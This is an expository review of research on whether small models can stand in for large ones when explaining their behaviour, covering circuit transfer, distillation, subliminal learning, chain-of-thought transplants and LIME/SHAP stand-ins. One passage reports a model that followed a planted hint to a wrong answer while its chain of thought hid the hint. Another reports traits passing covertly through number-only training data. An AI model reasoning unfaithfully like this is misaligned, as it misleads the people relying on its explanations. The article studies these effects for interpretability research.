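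Comparing where parts are located can mislead for a similar reason. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) found that models with more layers handle a certain grammatical relation in earlier layers, although models of every size use one shared mechanism for its different forms. Even within a single model, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for variants of the same task shared on average between 30% and 66% of their most important connections. An overlap of 40% between two models may therefore reveal very little about whether they work the same way. One reason, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), is that circuits researchers find with different inputs can look different but share the same core of heads that copy earlier text.

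Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, asked a more practical question: can a small model's circuit help locate a large model's? They scored the importance of each part of the small model and trained a mapping from those scores to the parts of the large one. They then measured how well the large model's behaviour survived when only the selected parts worked normally. These are the best results for multiple-choice questions, with a column added for how far the mapping closed the gap between an untrained mapping and a direct search of the large model:

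| Small → large model | Untrained mapping | Trained mapping | Direct search | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama 3, 1B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B → 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

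Shao and colleagues report the trained score as a share of the direct score, which is 28% to 33% for the Qwen pairs. But an untrained mapping already reaches 22% to 25%, so the small Qwen models helped very little. The first Llama result is better, partly because the direct search did poorly on the 3-billion-parameter model. But when the team shuffled the small model's importance scores, the result fell from 0.48 to 0.27, so the small model's information did matter there.

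This is evidence that some parts play corresponding roles in the two models. That is closer to a similarity in process than to a similarity in output, but it doesn't show that the parts carry out the same steps. The team also had to run the large model with altered activations to train the mapping, so only the company that owns a closed model could use the method on it.

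## Does training a small model to imitate a large one copy its reasoning?

A developer can train a small model to imitate the target instead of looking for one that already works like it. Such a student seems the best candidate for link two because it learns its behaviour from the target. How much of the target's process it also learns depends first on what the training compares in the two models.

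### What the training compares

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced the standard method in 2015. It has four steps, as Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) set out in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*:

1. Give the same input to the target and the student.
2. Take the raw score z that each model computes for every possible answer.
3. Turn each model's scores into probabilities, using a "temperature" τ: p_j = exp(z_j ÷ τ) ÷ Σ_k exp(z_k ÷ τ).
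4. Adjust the student's weights to lower the loss, where p stands for the target's probabilities and q for the student's:

loss = −τ² × Σ_j p_j × log q_j

The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the target's. A temperature above 1 flattens both sets, which gives the unlikely answers more influence. If a target gives three answers 90%, 9% and 1% at τ = 1, it gives them about 53%, 30% and 17% at τ = 4. The student then learns that the second answer is more plausible than the third, which it could not learn from a label that gives only the correct answer.

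DeepSeek trained R1's students in another way, on text that R1 had written. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, give the loss for this kind of training:

loss = −Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

Here x is the problem and y_t is the t-th token of the target's solution. The student learns to make each token likely given the ones before it. The formula no longer includes the target's probabilities, only one of the many texts it could have produced. Every token also counts equally, whether it belongs to a decisive step or to filler such as "let me think".

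Neither loss includes either model's activations. The first constrains the student's answers on the training inputs, and the second constrains its text. A student trained on Claude's explanations of addition would learn to write that it carries the 1, but it could add by carrying, by Claude's two parallel paths or by some third method with the same loss. Keeping only solutions with correct answers doesn't solve this. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of what makes good training text, students scored 16.2 points lower on a mathematics test when the model that wrote their training solutions had been shown the answer.

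### Students that disagree with their targets

Training a small model to imitate a large one might not even copy its answers. Stanton's team tested this with image classifiers. In the most informative experiments, the student had the same design as the target, so it could in principle match the target perfectly by ending up with the same weights.

On handwritten digits, a student network trained to imitate a small target network agreed with it on over 99% of test images. When the target was a larger network, ResNet-56, classifying photographs into the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, agreement stayed below 80%, even with thousands of artificial images added to the training data. With few added images, the student was more accurate than the target, which was possible only because it had failed to match the target's predictions.

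Stanton and colleagues tested possible causes of the imperfect agreement between student and target. Using a bigger student barely raised agreement, and results were similar with another network design and on a text task. When the target combined five networks, the best way of varying the training images raised agreement to only 86%. Students trained on a completely different target often agreed with this one nearly as well, so much of the agreement came from both models giving the correct answer.

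The main cause turned out to be optimisation, the process that adjusts the weights. Students disagreed with their targets even on the images they had trained on. A smaller network, ResNet-20, matched its target on 79% of these after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000. The team then started students part of the way towards the solution:

starting weights = λ × target's final weights + (1 − λ) × random weights

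With λ at 0.25 or below, the student converged to a poor solution, while at 0.375 it reached almost 100% agreement. Training reduces error by gradually adjusting the starting weights, and at the lower values of λ those weights were too far from a good solution to reach it. Starting the student from the same random weights as the target made almost no difference (77.1% agreement on test images, against 77.2%).

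These were image networks that mostly started from random weights, whereas today's students start as capable language models, but recent studies still find a gap between students and their targets. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found agreement below 100% in every case, although students that agreed more with their targets also gained more from distillation. In small language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that strong students often departed from their targets' outputs on complex reasoning tasks. A student's high test score is therefore no evidence of high fidelity, and even a student with high fidelity might reach its outputs by a different process, as the loan example showed.

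### Inside the student

Two teams have compared the circuits of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, and DistilGPT-2, its six-layer student. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, had both models continue number sequences hidden among other words ("Van done in 1. Hat done in 2."). They matched the heads that did similar jobs and disabled each one to see how far the model's preference for the right number fell:

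| Job | Head in GPT-2 | Fall | Head in DistilGPT-2 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers | Layer 4, head 4 | 33% | Layer 2, head 4 | 88% |
| Moves them to the end of the text | Layer 7, head 11 | 42% | Layer 3, head 11 | 73% |
| Works out the next number | Layer 9, head 1 | 35% | Layer 4, head 1 | 78% |

The student kept GPT-2's main steps but depended far more on each attention head than GPT-2 did. It had also lost one of those heads and seemed to have merged the work of two other components into one.

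The three matched heads are weak evidence that distillation copies a process, because they probably came from weights copied before training. DistilGPT-2's makers started it with every other layer of GPT-2, and each matched head has the same number within its layer in both models. With 12 heads per layer, three such matches would occur about once in 1,700 cases if the numbering were unrelated.

Even with this head start, one circuit disappeared. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) tested whether each model completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 was right 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 35.2%, which is worse than choosing between the two names at random. None of the student's heads copied the right name. On a second task, completing "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, the student scored 87.3% against GPT-2's 94.0%. The head that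 compares the years had survived. It was again GPT-2's head 1 of layer 9, now in the student's layer 4. Copied weights explain this more simply than Faumi and Sumanathilaka's account, in which the student actively moves the mechanism.

Haskins and Adams also propose a score for how closely two models' internal workings align, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 score 0.92 on the name task, yet the reported averages imply that the student preferred the wrong name there too. GPT-2 scores 0.77 on number sequences with DistilBERT, a different type of model that wasn't trained to imitate it. The highest reported scores, about 0.98, are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its 4-billion-parameter student, but they can't establish that the two share a process, because a pair can score 0.92 on a task the student fails.

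A developer who wants the student to copy the target's process as well as its answers can train it to do both. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) trains a student to match chosen circuits in its target, and *OPMD* (2026) feeds the target's activations into the student during training. *OPMD* found that accurately reproducing the target's activations wasn't enough, because the student's later layers couldn't necessarily use them. Both methods need access to the target's internals.

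### What R1's students take over

R1's students are Qwen and Llama models, so they contain no copied layers of R1. Most of what researchers know about their internals comes from comparing them with the same models before distillation. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025) makes this comparison for the students with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Baek and Tegmark trained a *crosscoder*, a network that describes the activations of two models with one shared list of features, and looked for features that only one model used.

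Most features appeared in both models. Those specific to the students included one for self-correction, which is active around the word "Wait", and one for checking a calculation. Removing such features made the related words much less likely in the student and hardly affected the original model. Strengthening a single feature made a student check its answer to "What is 5−1?" over and over. So distillation changed the computation in ways that affect behaviour. But the comparison did not include R1, so it can't show whether R1 corrects itself by the same means.

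Experiments that alter the students' training text give some indirect evidence. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained models on altered long chains of thought. Wrong answers or missing reasoning keywords made little difference to the results, but the structure of the chains was critical. Earlier work cited in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found that the benefit of training on rationales could survive even when they were shuffled. The findings differ on whether order matters, perhaps because the studies used different kinds of reasoning text. Both count against the idea that a student improves by adopting the target's particular steps.

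Some student models learn to imitate a reasoning model's style without getting better at mathematics. Kim's team trained three models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on solutions from reasoning models and from blends of these with short-answer models. In 41 of the 54 pairings of a student with a model or blend, the student scored lower on mathematics than it had before training. The team could largely suppress a student's reflective style by removing a few directions from the changes training made to its weights, though removing random directions of equal size often worked nearly as well.

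In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) computed how likely each sentence in distilled models' answers was under the target, the student before distillation and the student after it. They attributed a sentence to the target if it was much more likely under the target than under the original student. They called a sentence "boosted" if those two models gave it roughly the same probability but distillation changed the student's probability, usually upwards. These two classes made up over 70% of the sentences. The target's sentences were most common near the start, where the model analyses the question and makes a plan. Boosted sentences, which the student could already have written before distillation, became common soon after.

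Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested whether R1's six students wrote more tokens on the problems where R1 did. Within each type of task, the students' lengths correlated with R1's at 0.32 on average, compared with 0.39 for models not trained on R1's text. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.09), but if training on R1's text had taught the students to vary their effort across problems as R1 does, their correlation should have been clearly higher than the comparison models'.

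Distillation must have changed which problems get long answers, and the changes mostly didn't bring the students' pattern closer to R1's. Hu and colleagues conclude that students simply stretch their old answers by a factor of about 2.44, but that factor can't be the same for every problem. If it were, the correlation between the logarithm of answer length and the time people need for the same problems would have stayed the same. Instead, it fell from 0.53 to 0.34. Length is also a crude measure of reasoning, especially on tasks that are easy for most of these models.

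There is some evidence on the other side. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) measured which sentences of a solution a model attends to most. After a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on solutions from one of R1's students, the sentences it attended to most matched that student's more closely. This is an internal measure, but two models can attend to the same sentences and still use them differently. The evidence from coding agents' actions is mixed. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter student of Claude 3.7 Sonnet used all of Claude's types of action but shared only about 20% of its specific patterns of tool use.

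DeepSeek's recommendation to study the smaller models distilled from R1 makes sense for questions about long chains of thought in general, but a claim about R1 itself needs to be tested on R1.

### Traits that the text never mentions

A student can also inherit traits that no reader would find in its training text, which Cloud and colleagues called *subliminal learning* in 2025. For example, they told a model that it loved owls, had it continue lists of random numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything but numbers. They then trained a second copy of the same model on the numbers, without the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named owls far more often than it had before the training.

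The effect seemed to require both models to start with the same weights. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), Cloud's team proved that, under certain conditions, a student that starts with the same weights as its target moves towards the target in general when it imitates any of the target's outputs. The team found no transfer between models with different starting weights.

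Newer experiments show that transfer between different models is possible but usually weak. Tang and colleagues varied what two Pythia models of 160 million parameters had in common. They counted a run as a success if the student favoured the chosen animal more than every comparison student did:

| What the two models shared | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same finished model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
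| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

In a second model family, OLMo, shared starting weights gave no clear advantage, but using the same finished model still did. This fits Stanton's finding that starting a student from the target's original random weights helped little, but starting it near the target's final weights made a large difference.

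Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the weights instead of the weights themselves. In their tests, transfer peaked with a medium-sized add-on and vanished when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the tests with the learning rate tuned separately for each size. The peak disappeared, and the smallest add-on worked best. After training on the same 25,800 number lists from a model that preferred cats, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, while one with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time. Training all the weights also passed on the preference once there was far more data, so LoRA strengthens the effect but is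 not its only cause.

In subliminal learning, the student may inherit some of the target's computation as well as its behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the instruction to love owls works like a direction added to the target's activations, and that training on the numbers recreates that direction in the student. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Morgulis and Hewitt, who added such a direction to a target by hand and found that it partly reappeared in the student. The directions depend heavily on the individual model, which would explain why they transfer poorly to a different one.

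Abilities can pass through unrelated training data too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a target model trained to count letters wrote answers to unrelated instructions. Training a student with the same base model on those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy by up to 32.5 percentage points. A student from another family, Nemotron, stayed at about 9.5%, although it could learn the task when trained on it directly.

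The hidden part of a target model's behaviour transfers best to a copy of that model. But a copy is as large and as expensive to run as the original, and outsiders can't get a copy of a closed model.

### Giving one model's reasoning to another

Another way to look for shared reasoning is to hand one model's chain of thought to a second model and see whether it reaches the same answer. A small experiment from 2026, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, did this with misleading text. The chains came from R1's 14-billion-parameter student. It had seen a hint that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong option, followed the hint and never mentioned it. The experimenter gave these chains to two smaller models without the hint and counted how often they chose the hinted option:

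| Model that continued the chain | No reasoning supplied | Full chain supplied | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 14B model itself | 30.3% | 99.3% | 69.0 points |
| R1's 1.5B student | 28.7% | 92.5% | 63.8 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.6% | 77.1% | 46.5 points |

The 1.5B model, which is related to the 14B model, showed 92% of the original effect, and Qwen3-1.7B showed 67%. This is weak evidence that related models reason alike, because there was only one model of each kind, the 14B figures cover 28 questions while the others cover 36, and the 14B model was easy to sway on these questions. Qwen3-1.7B is also not entirely unrelated to the 14B model, since all three models come from the Qwen family.

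A control experiment gives a simpler explanation. Chains supporting the correct answer shifted the small models' answers about as much as misleading chains did (57.3 points for the 1.5B model and 47.6 for Qwen3-1.7B). Qwen3-1.7B mainly resisted chains that contradicted the answer it was already likely to give, right or wrong. It showed no sign of detecting misleading reasoning.

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) found in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* that five models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters also tended to follow supplied text. On medical calculations, two models gave the same answer 25% of the time by default and up to 66% when given the same reasoning with explicit statements of the answer removed. Some of the new agreement was on wrong answers. The smallest model got 14% right with its own reasoning and 34% with that of QwQ-32B, which itself scored 38%, so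 the smallest model could follow steps that it couldn't have produced. Pal and colleagues therefore treat this effect as a different property from faithfulness.

In the two-line scheme for a chain of thought, a transplant holds the reasoning r fixed and compares only how the models get from r to an answer. It doesn't show why the first model wrote r, and in the professor experiment the real reason was a hint that r leaves out. The chains gave a false explanation of the 14B model's answers, but they still led a related model to the same answers nine times out of ten.

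## Do word-importance explanations computed on a small model hold for a large one?

In the professor experiment, the chains of thought left out the remark that had decided the answer. An investigator could have found that remark without reading any reasoning, by deleting parts of the prompt and checking when the answer changed. Some methods do this systematically and score each word by its effect on the answer. They work on closed models but need many queries, so Liu's team ran them on stand-ins. Nobody reads what the stand-in writes, so link one doesn't matter here. Link two now requires only that the stand-in react to the same words as the target, even if it processes them differently.

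### How LIME and Kernel SHAP score words

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It describes a model's behaviour around one prompt with a formula simple enough for a person to read. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) outlines the procedure, which for text works like this:

1. Make about 1,000 altered versions of the prompt, each with some words deleted at random.
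2. Record the model's output for each version.
3. Give more weight to the versions that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a formula g(z) = b + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ to the outputs, where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing.
5. Read off the scores w₁ to wₙ. A large positive score means that the word pushed the model towards its answer.

Suppose a model judges whether the review "not bad" is positive. With only two words there are four versions, and these are invented probabilities. For simplicity, all four versions have equal weight:

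| Words left | Model's probability of "positive" | Formula's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| not | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| bad | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| none | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The best-fitting formula is 0.20 + 0.40 for "not" + 0.10 for "bad". It gives "bad" a slightly positive score, although "bad" on its own makes the review sound much worse. A formula that only adds up word scores can't represent how "not" reverses "bad".

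Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, also fits such a formula, but its scores follow a rule from game theory for dividing credit. A word's score is the average change it would make to the output if the words were added to an empty prompt one at a time, in every possible order. Adding "not" first changes nothing, and adding it second raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.90, so its score is 0.40. "Bad" scores 0.10, the average of −0.30 when added first and +0.50 when added second. The two scores add up to 0.50, the difference between the full prompt and the empty one.

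A long prompt has too many orders to try. Kernel SHAP instead takes a sample of altered versions, as LIME does, and weights a version that keeps k of the n words by

weight = (n − 1) ÷ [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. In a ten-word prompt, a version with one word left gets a weight of 0.1 and a version with five gets about 0.0014. With these weights, the fitted scores approximate the averages over all orders.

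The fitted formula is itself a simplified copy of the model, so *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, advises checking how accurately it mimics the model near the prompt in question. Liu and colleagues measure this as

fidelity = average over altered prompts z of L(f(z), g(z))

Here f is the model, g is the formula, and L is 1 if they give the same answer and 0 if they don't. In the example, the formula is wrong only when "not" appears alone, so its fidelity is 75%. To test a stand-in, the team fits g to the stand-in's outputs and compares g's predictions with the target's answers. Errors can come from the formula, the difference between the two models, or both.

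### How well a stand-in's scores predict the target

Liu's team tested 12 models from 2024: seven Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, two Llama 3.1 models, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The team explained the models' verdicts on 2,210 sentences from film reviews, their answers to 1,321 MMLU questions in five subjects, and their short answers to 200 factual questions. On the first two tasks, the team read each answer from the first token's probabilities, so the models wrote no reasoning before answering.

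The paper reports that explanations from stand-ins achieve "over 90% fidelity". This figure is the fidelity of the stand-in's explanations divided by the fidelity of explanations computed on the target itself, which also make mistakes. On computer science questions, for example, explanations from Qwen 32B correctly predict 88.88% of Qwen 32B's own answers to altered prompts. Explanations from the 14-billion-parameter model predict 81.78% of them, a ratio of 92%, and those from the 0.5-billion-parameter model predict 61.47%, a ratio of 69%.

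Those figures cover all the computer science questions. The team also reports results for only the questions on which both models gave the same answer to the unaltered prompt. With Qwen 32B as the target, the LIME results are:

| Source of the explanation | Computer science, all | Computer science, same answer | Chemistry, all | Chemistry, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B itself | 88.9% | 88.9% | 88.6% | 88.6% |
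| Qwen 14B | 81.8% | 84.1% | 73.7% | 77.3% |
| Qwen 7B | 81.3% | 82.3% | 68.9% | 76.9% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 61.5% | 78.5% | 52.6% | 70.9% |

The filter helps the smallest model most. On computer science, it raises that model's ratio from 69% to 88%, so much of its low score came from explaining an answer that the target hadn't given. A stand-in can therefore become much more faithful just by giving the target's answer, whichever words it relies on.

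The stand-ins do worse on chemistry. Even on questions with matching answers, the 14B model reached only 87% of the direct figure. None of the other 11 models reached 90%, although Qwen 72B narrowly missed it. The team reports that the 7B and 14B models both exceed 90% for GPT-4o, but on chemistry questions with matching answers, their explanations predicted only 73% to 74% of GPT-4o's answers. That would be 90% of the direct figure only if GPT-4o's own explanations scored 82% or less, but those of the Qwen and Llama models scored between 86% and 90%. A stand-in can therefore have a good average and still do much worse in one subject.

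### Screening a stand-in before using it

Liu's team doesn't recommend using a stand-in on trust. They first test it on the task as a whole, using only inputs on which the two models agree. For each sampled input they compute

d = stand-in's fidelity − 0.9 × direct fidelity

They then calculate a 99% confidence interval for the average of d. If the whole interval is above zero, the stand-in passes, and if it is below zero, the stand-in fails. Otherwise they add another input, up to 50, and reject the stand-in if the result is still unclear. Once a stand-in passes, they use its explanation for any new input on which both models give the same answer. For other inputs, they compute the explanation on the target.

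The test can detect a stand-in that uses a different rule. In the loan example, one model used only the postcode and the other used only income. Suppose an applicant has a northern postcode and a high income, and each model refuses if the detail it uses is missing. Both models approve the full application and refuse the empty one, but they disagree when only one detail is left. The stand-in's explanation would have a fidelity of 50%, compared with 100% for a direct explanation, and a task made up of such cases would fail the test.

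But the test only measures a stand-in's average fidelity. If a stand-in reached 97% of the direct fidelity on most inputs and 50% on one input in twenty, its average would still be about 95%. The later check on each new input compares only the two answers, so it wouldn't identify the inputs with low fidelity.

In experiments, 98.9% of the stand-ins that passed met the 90% standard on average, and the rest averaged more than 89%. The team recalculates the interval after every new input and stops once the whole interval is above zero. This makes an unsuitable stand-in more likely to pass by chance than the 99% confidence level suggests, but it seems to have done little harm here. The test also rejected some suitable stand-ins. It accepted 76% to 80% of suitable stand-ins with LIME, depending on the task, and at least 96% with Kernel SHAP.

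The test needs direct explanations for up to 50 inputs, so it is worthwhile only for someone with many more to explain. Suppose an investigator has 1,000 inputs, uses 50 for the test, and finds that the models disagree on another 100. The investigator then needs 150 direct explanations instead of 1,000, which cuts computation by 85% if we ignore the computation used to run the small model.

Liu and colleagues report savings of up to 88.2% with GPT-4o as the target. Savings were smaller when the target was cheaper or the models disagreed more often. With LIME on MMLU and stand-ins that also charged for access, savings averaged about 71% for GPT-4o and 45% for Qwen 14B.

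### When a high ratio is less impressive than it looks

The film review results show why the ratio needs a baseline. Explanations from Qwen 0.5B predicted that model's own answers 98.8% of the time, a higher rate than any larger Qwen or Llama model's explanations had for its own answers. But they predicted Qwen 14B's answers only 18.2% of the time, when random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The most likely reason is that the 0.5B model nearly always gives the same answer whatever words remain, while the 14B model usually gives the opposite answer.

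If so, a formula that always gave that other answer, and did not use the words at all, would match the 14B model about 81.8% of the time. The 14B model's own explanations match it 92.2% of the time, so the formula would reach 89% of their score and almost meet the team's standard. Explanations from Qwen 3B matched 89.3% of the time. That is 97% of the score of the 14B model's own explanations, but it closes only 72% of the gap between the formula and those explanations.

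The ratio can also be high because the direct explanation is poor. With Kernel SHAP, explanations computed on Qwen 1.5B predicted its verdicts on film reviews only 60.1% of the time, while those computed on Llama 70B predicted Qwen's verdicts 75.7% of the time. The ratio is 126% because direct Kernel SHAP produced a bad approximation, not because Llama is a better source on Qwen's reasoning than Qwen is.

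Fidelity also compares predictions rather than importance scores. Breiman found that two equations can predict about equally well while relying on different variables. An investigator who wants to know which word mattered most would also have to compare the two rankings of words.

### Using the scores to edit prompts

Liu's team also tested whether the scores were useful, and included random deletion as a baseline. Users often put worked examples in a prompt to show a model what to do, and each example adds to the cost. The team scored the examples with Kernel SHAP and removed the least important ones, stopping before GPT-4o's performance fell below 90% of its original level. These are the shares of examples they could remove, with a column added for how far the stand-in closed the gap between random deletion and direct scores:

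| Task | Random | Stand-in's scores | GPT-4o's own scores | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 29.0% | 41.0% | 49.2% | 59% |
| Computer science | 35.6% | 43.0% | 50.2% | 51% |
| World history | 43.4% | 52.0% | 57.0% | 63% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 58.8% | 70.1% | 75.5% | 68% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 25.3% | 35.5% | 37.2% | 86% |

Across the experiment's eight tasks, the stand-ins' scores allowed 91.7% as much compression as GPT-4o's own. Random deletion allowed 76%, so the stand-ins closed about 65% of the gap between random deletion and GPT-4o's scores. They also outperformed two specialised compression methods. This is good evidence that their scores contain information about GPT-4o's behaviour, though a fair amount is missing.

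In a second experiment, the team added harmful examples to a prompt until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%, then removed every example with a negative score. On film reviews, accuracy recovered to 94.0% with the stand-in's scores, 94.2% with GPT-4o's own and 87.1% with random deletion. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the figures were 90.7%, 91.5% and 79.6%. The stand-ins' scores worked nearly as well as GPT-4o's own, but an example that lowers one model's accuracy may lower most models' accuracy, so a small model could identify it without closely resembling GPT-4o.

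### Letting the stand-in do only part of the work

Discarding every disagreement removes many of the questions that are too hard for the small model. An earlier method avoids this by never asking the stand-in for an answer. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, scored the passages that a model receives along with a question. They took the target's answer R and measured how much less likely it became when they removed a passage s from the context C:

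score(s) = log p(R | question, C) − log p(R | question, C without s)

For example, if removing a passage lowers the probability of the answer from 0.8 to 0.1, the score is log 8, or about 2.1. A stand-in can calculate this score for the target's answer even if the stand-in would have answered differently.

The team tested Llama and Qwen targets of about 70 billion parameters, using smaller models from the same families as stand-ins. On questions from HotpotQA, which supplies several passages with each question, the scores from Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters correlated highly with those from the 70-billion-parameter model. When a stand-in discarded the lower-scoring half of the passages, the remaining half contained 90% of the important ones. The target can rescore the remaining passages, which corrects some of the stand-in's errors.

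These conditions favour agreement because the models came from the same family and the task was to find an answer in supplied text. Any model that does this task well would rely on the passage containing the answer, so both models could rely on it even if they had little else in common.

In *Focus-LIME*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) divide the work in a similar way to score words in long documents. The team, which also developed the screening test, now warns that replacing the target entirely risks unfaithful explanations. The stand-in scores paragraphs, then sentences within the highest-scoring paragraphs, to select a small part of the document. The target then scores the words in that part, while the rest of the document stays unchanged.

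To test the scores, the team deleted up to 100 of the highest-scoring words and measured how far the target's probability for its answer fell. On legal contracts, with GPT-4o as the target, the average fall was 0.48 with the stand-in and 0.49 without it. Explanations taken entirely from the stand-in scored zero on this test, even with 10,000 altered versions per document. But ordinary LIME on GPT-4o also scored zero with 1,000 versions, so these failures don't show that the models relied on different words. A contract can have thousands of words, and there were probably too few altered versions to separate the words' effects.

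### Does LIME work better on larger models?

An earlier study had asked whether a model's size affects its own LIME explanations. Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, compared four versions of DeBERTaV3, a language model that classifies text, with 22 to 304 million parameters. They explained 100 answers from each version on each of three sets of questions. To estimate faithfulness, they deleted the highest-scoring words and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. To estimate plausibility, they compared those words with the ones people had highlighted:

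overlap = words in both sets ÷ words in either set

On common-sense questions, the fall in probability grew from 0.304 for the smallest model to 0.391 for the largest, while the overlap with people's highlights stayed at about 0.23. On the other question sets, the fall in probability also grew, but by less, and the overlap did not increase where the team could measure it. The larger models were also more accurate.

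A model can improve by using words that people wouldn't highlight, so the unchanged overlap need not be a sign, as Heyen and colleagues take it to be, that LIME's explanations may not match the models' real decision process. The apparent gain in faithfulness is also uncertain, because a more confident model starts with a higher probability, and deleting words can lower it more even if the explanation is no better. The measure also works badly for some answers. If a model says that one sentence neither follows from another nor contradicts it, deleting important words may well leave that answer unchanged. The study never used one model's explanation for another, so it doesn't show whether explanations transfer between models of different sizes.

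### Important words are not reasoning steps

Heyen and colleagues also point out that highlighted words can hardly express logical relations or how words depend on one another, as with "not bad". Word scores could also be identical for a proxy and the larger model even if the two use different methods. For example, Claude adds 36 and 59 by two parallel paths, while a proxy might carry the 1, but both need all four digits. Chlenski and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Surrogate Fidelity* that agreement between predictions isn't enough to justify applying findings about an open model's mechanisms to a closed one.

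Liu's results support using a screened stand-in to find which parts of a prompt affect a target's immediate answer. They don't cover targets that reason at length first, where deleting a word could change an early step and everything that follows from it. Liu's team expects small and large models to match less well on tasks such as complex symbolic logic. To handle this, the team goes back to the target whenever the stand-in fails the test or gives a different answer. This keeps the explanations accurate, but it means using the target most often on the hard problems for which people need a large model.

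## Can an outside model explain a model as well as it explains itself?

A sentence can explain how "not" reverses "bad", which scores for individual words can't express. To get such an explanation of a model's answer, an investigator can ask the model itself or an outside model that sees only the question and the answer. The model's own explanation should be better if it has information about its decision process that the outside model lacks. If it has no such information, a cheaper model could explain the answer equally well.

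### What a model might know about itself

Philosophers say that people have *privileged access* to their own minds. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example. You know whether you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from what you say and do. A language model would have privileged access if it had information about itself that an outsider with the same behavioural data lacked.

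A model can report correctly on itself without any such access. Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that after writing a sentence, a model could identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. But as *In-Context Neurofeedback* explains, later work found that the model was judging by the sentence's style. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was. Any reader could have made the same guess. In another study, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites, models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models'.

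Researchers therefore compare the model with an outsider that has similar information, and see which of them predicts or explains the model's behaviour better.

### How much explanations help

When Chen and colleagues tested explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, readers' predictions matched the models' answers to related yes-or-no questions about 80% of the time. When the team made a model justify the answer it had rejected, the figure fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the predictions depended on what the explanations said. But the team didn't measure how often people would have been right without the explanations, so we can't tell from the 80% how much the explanations helped.

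Mayne and colleagues build on this work, but they measure accuracy both with and without the explanation. Their score is the *normalised simulatability gain*, the share of errors removed that appeared in the comparison of small and large models:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

With Claude Opus 4.5 as the target, 74.00% of predictions were correct without explanations and 81.38% were correct with them. The explanations therefore removed a net 28.4% of the errors (0.0738 ÷ 0.26 = 0.284). This gain would be 100% if every prediction made with explanations were correct, and negative if the explanations made predictions less accurate overall.

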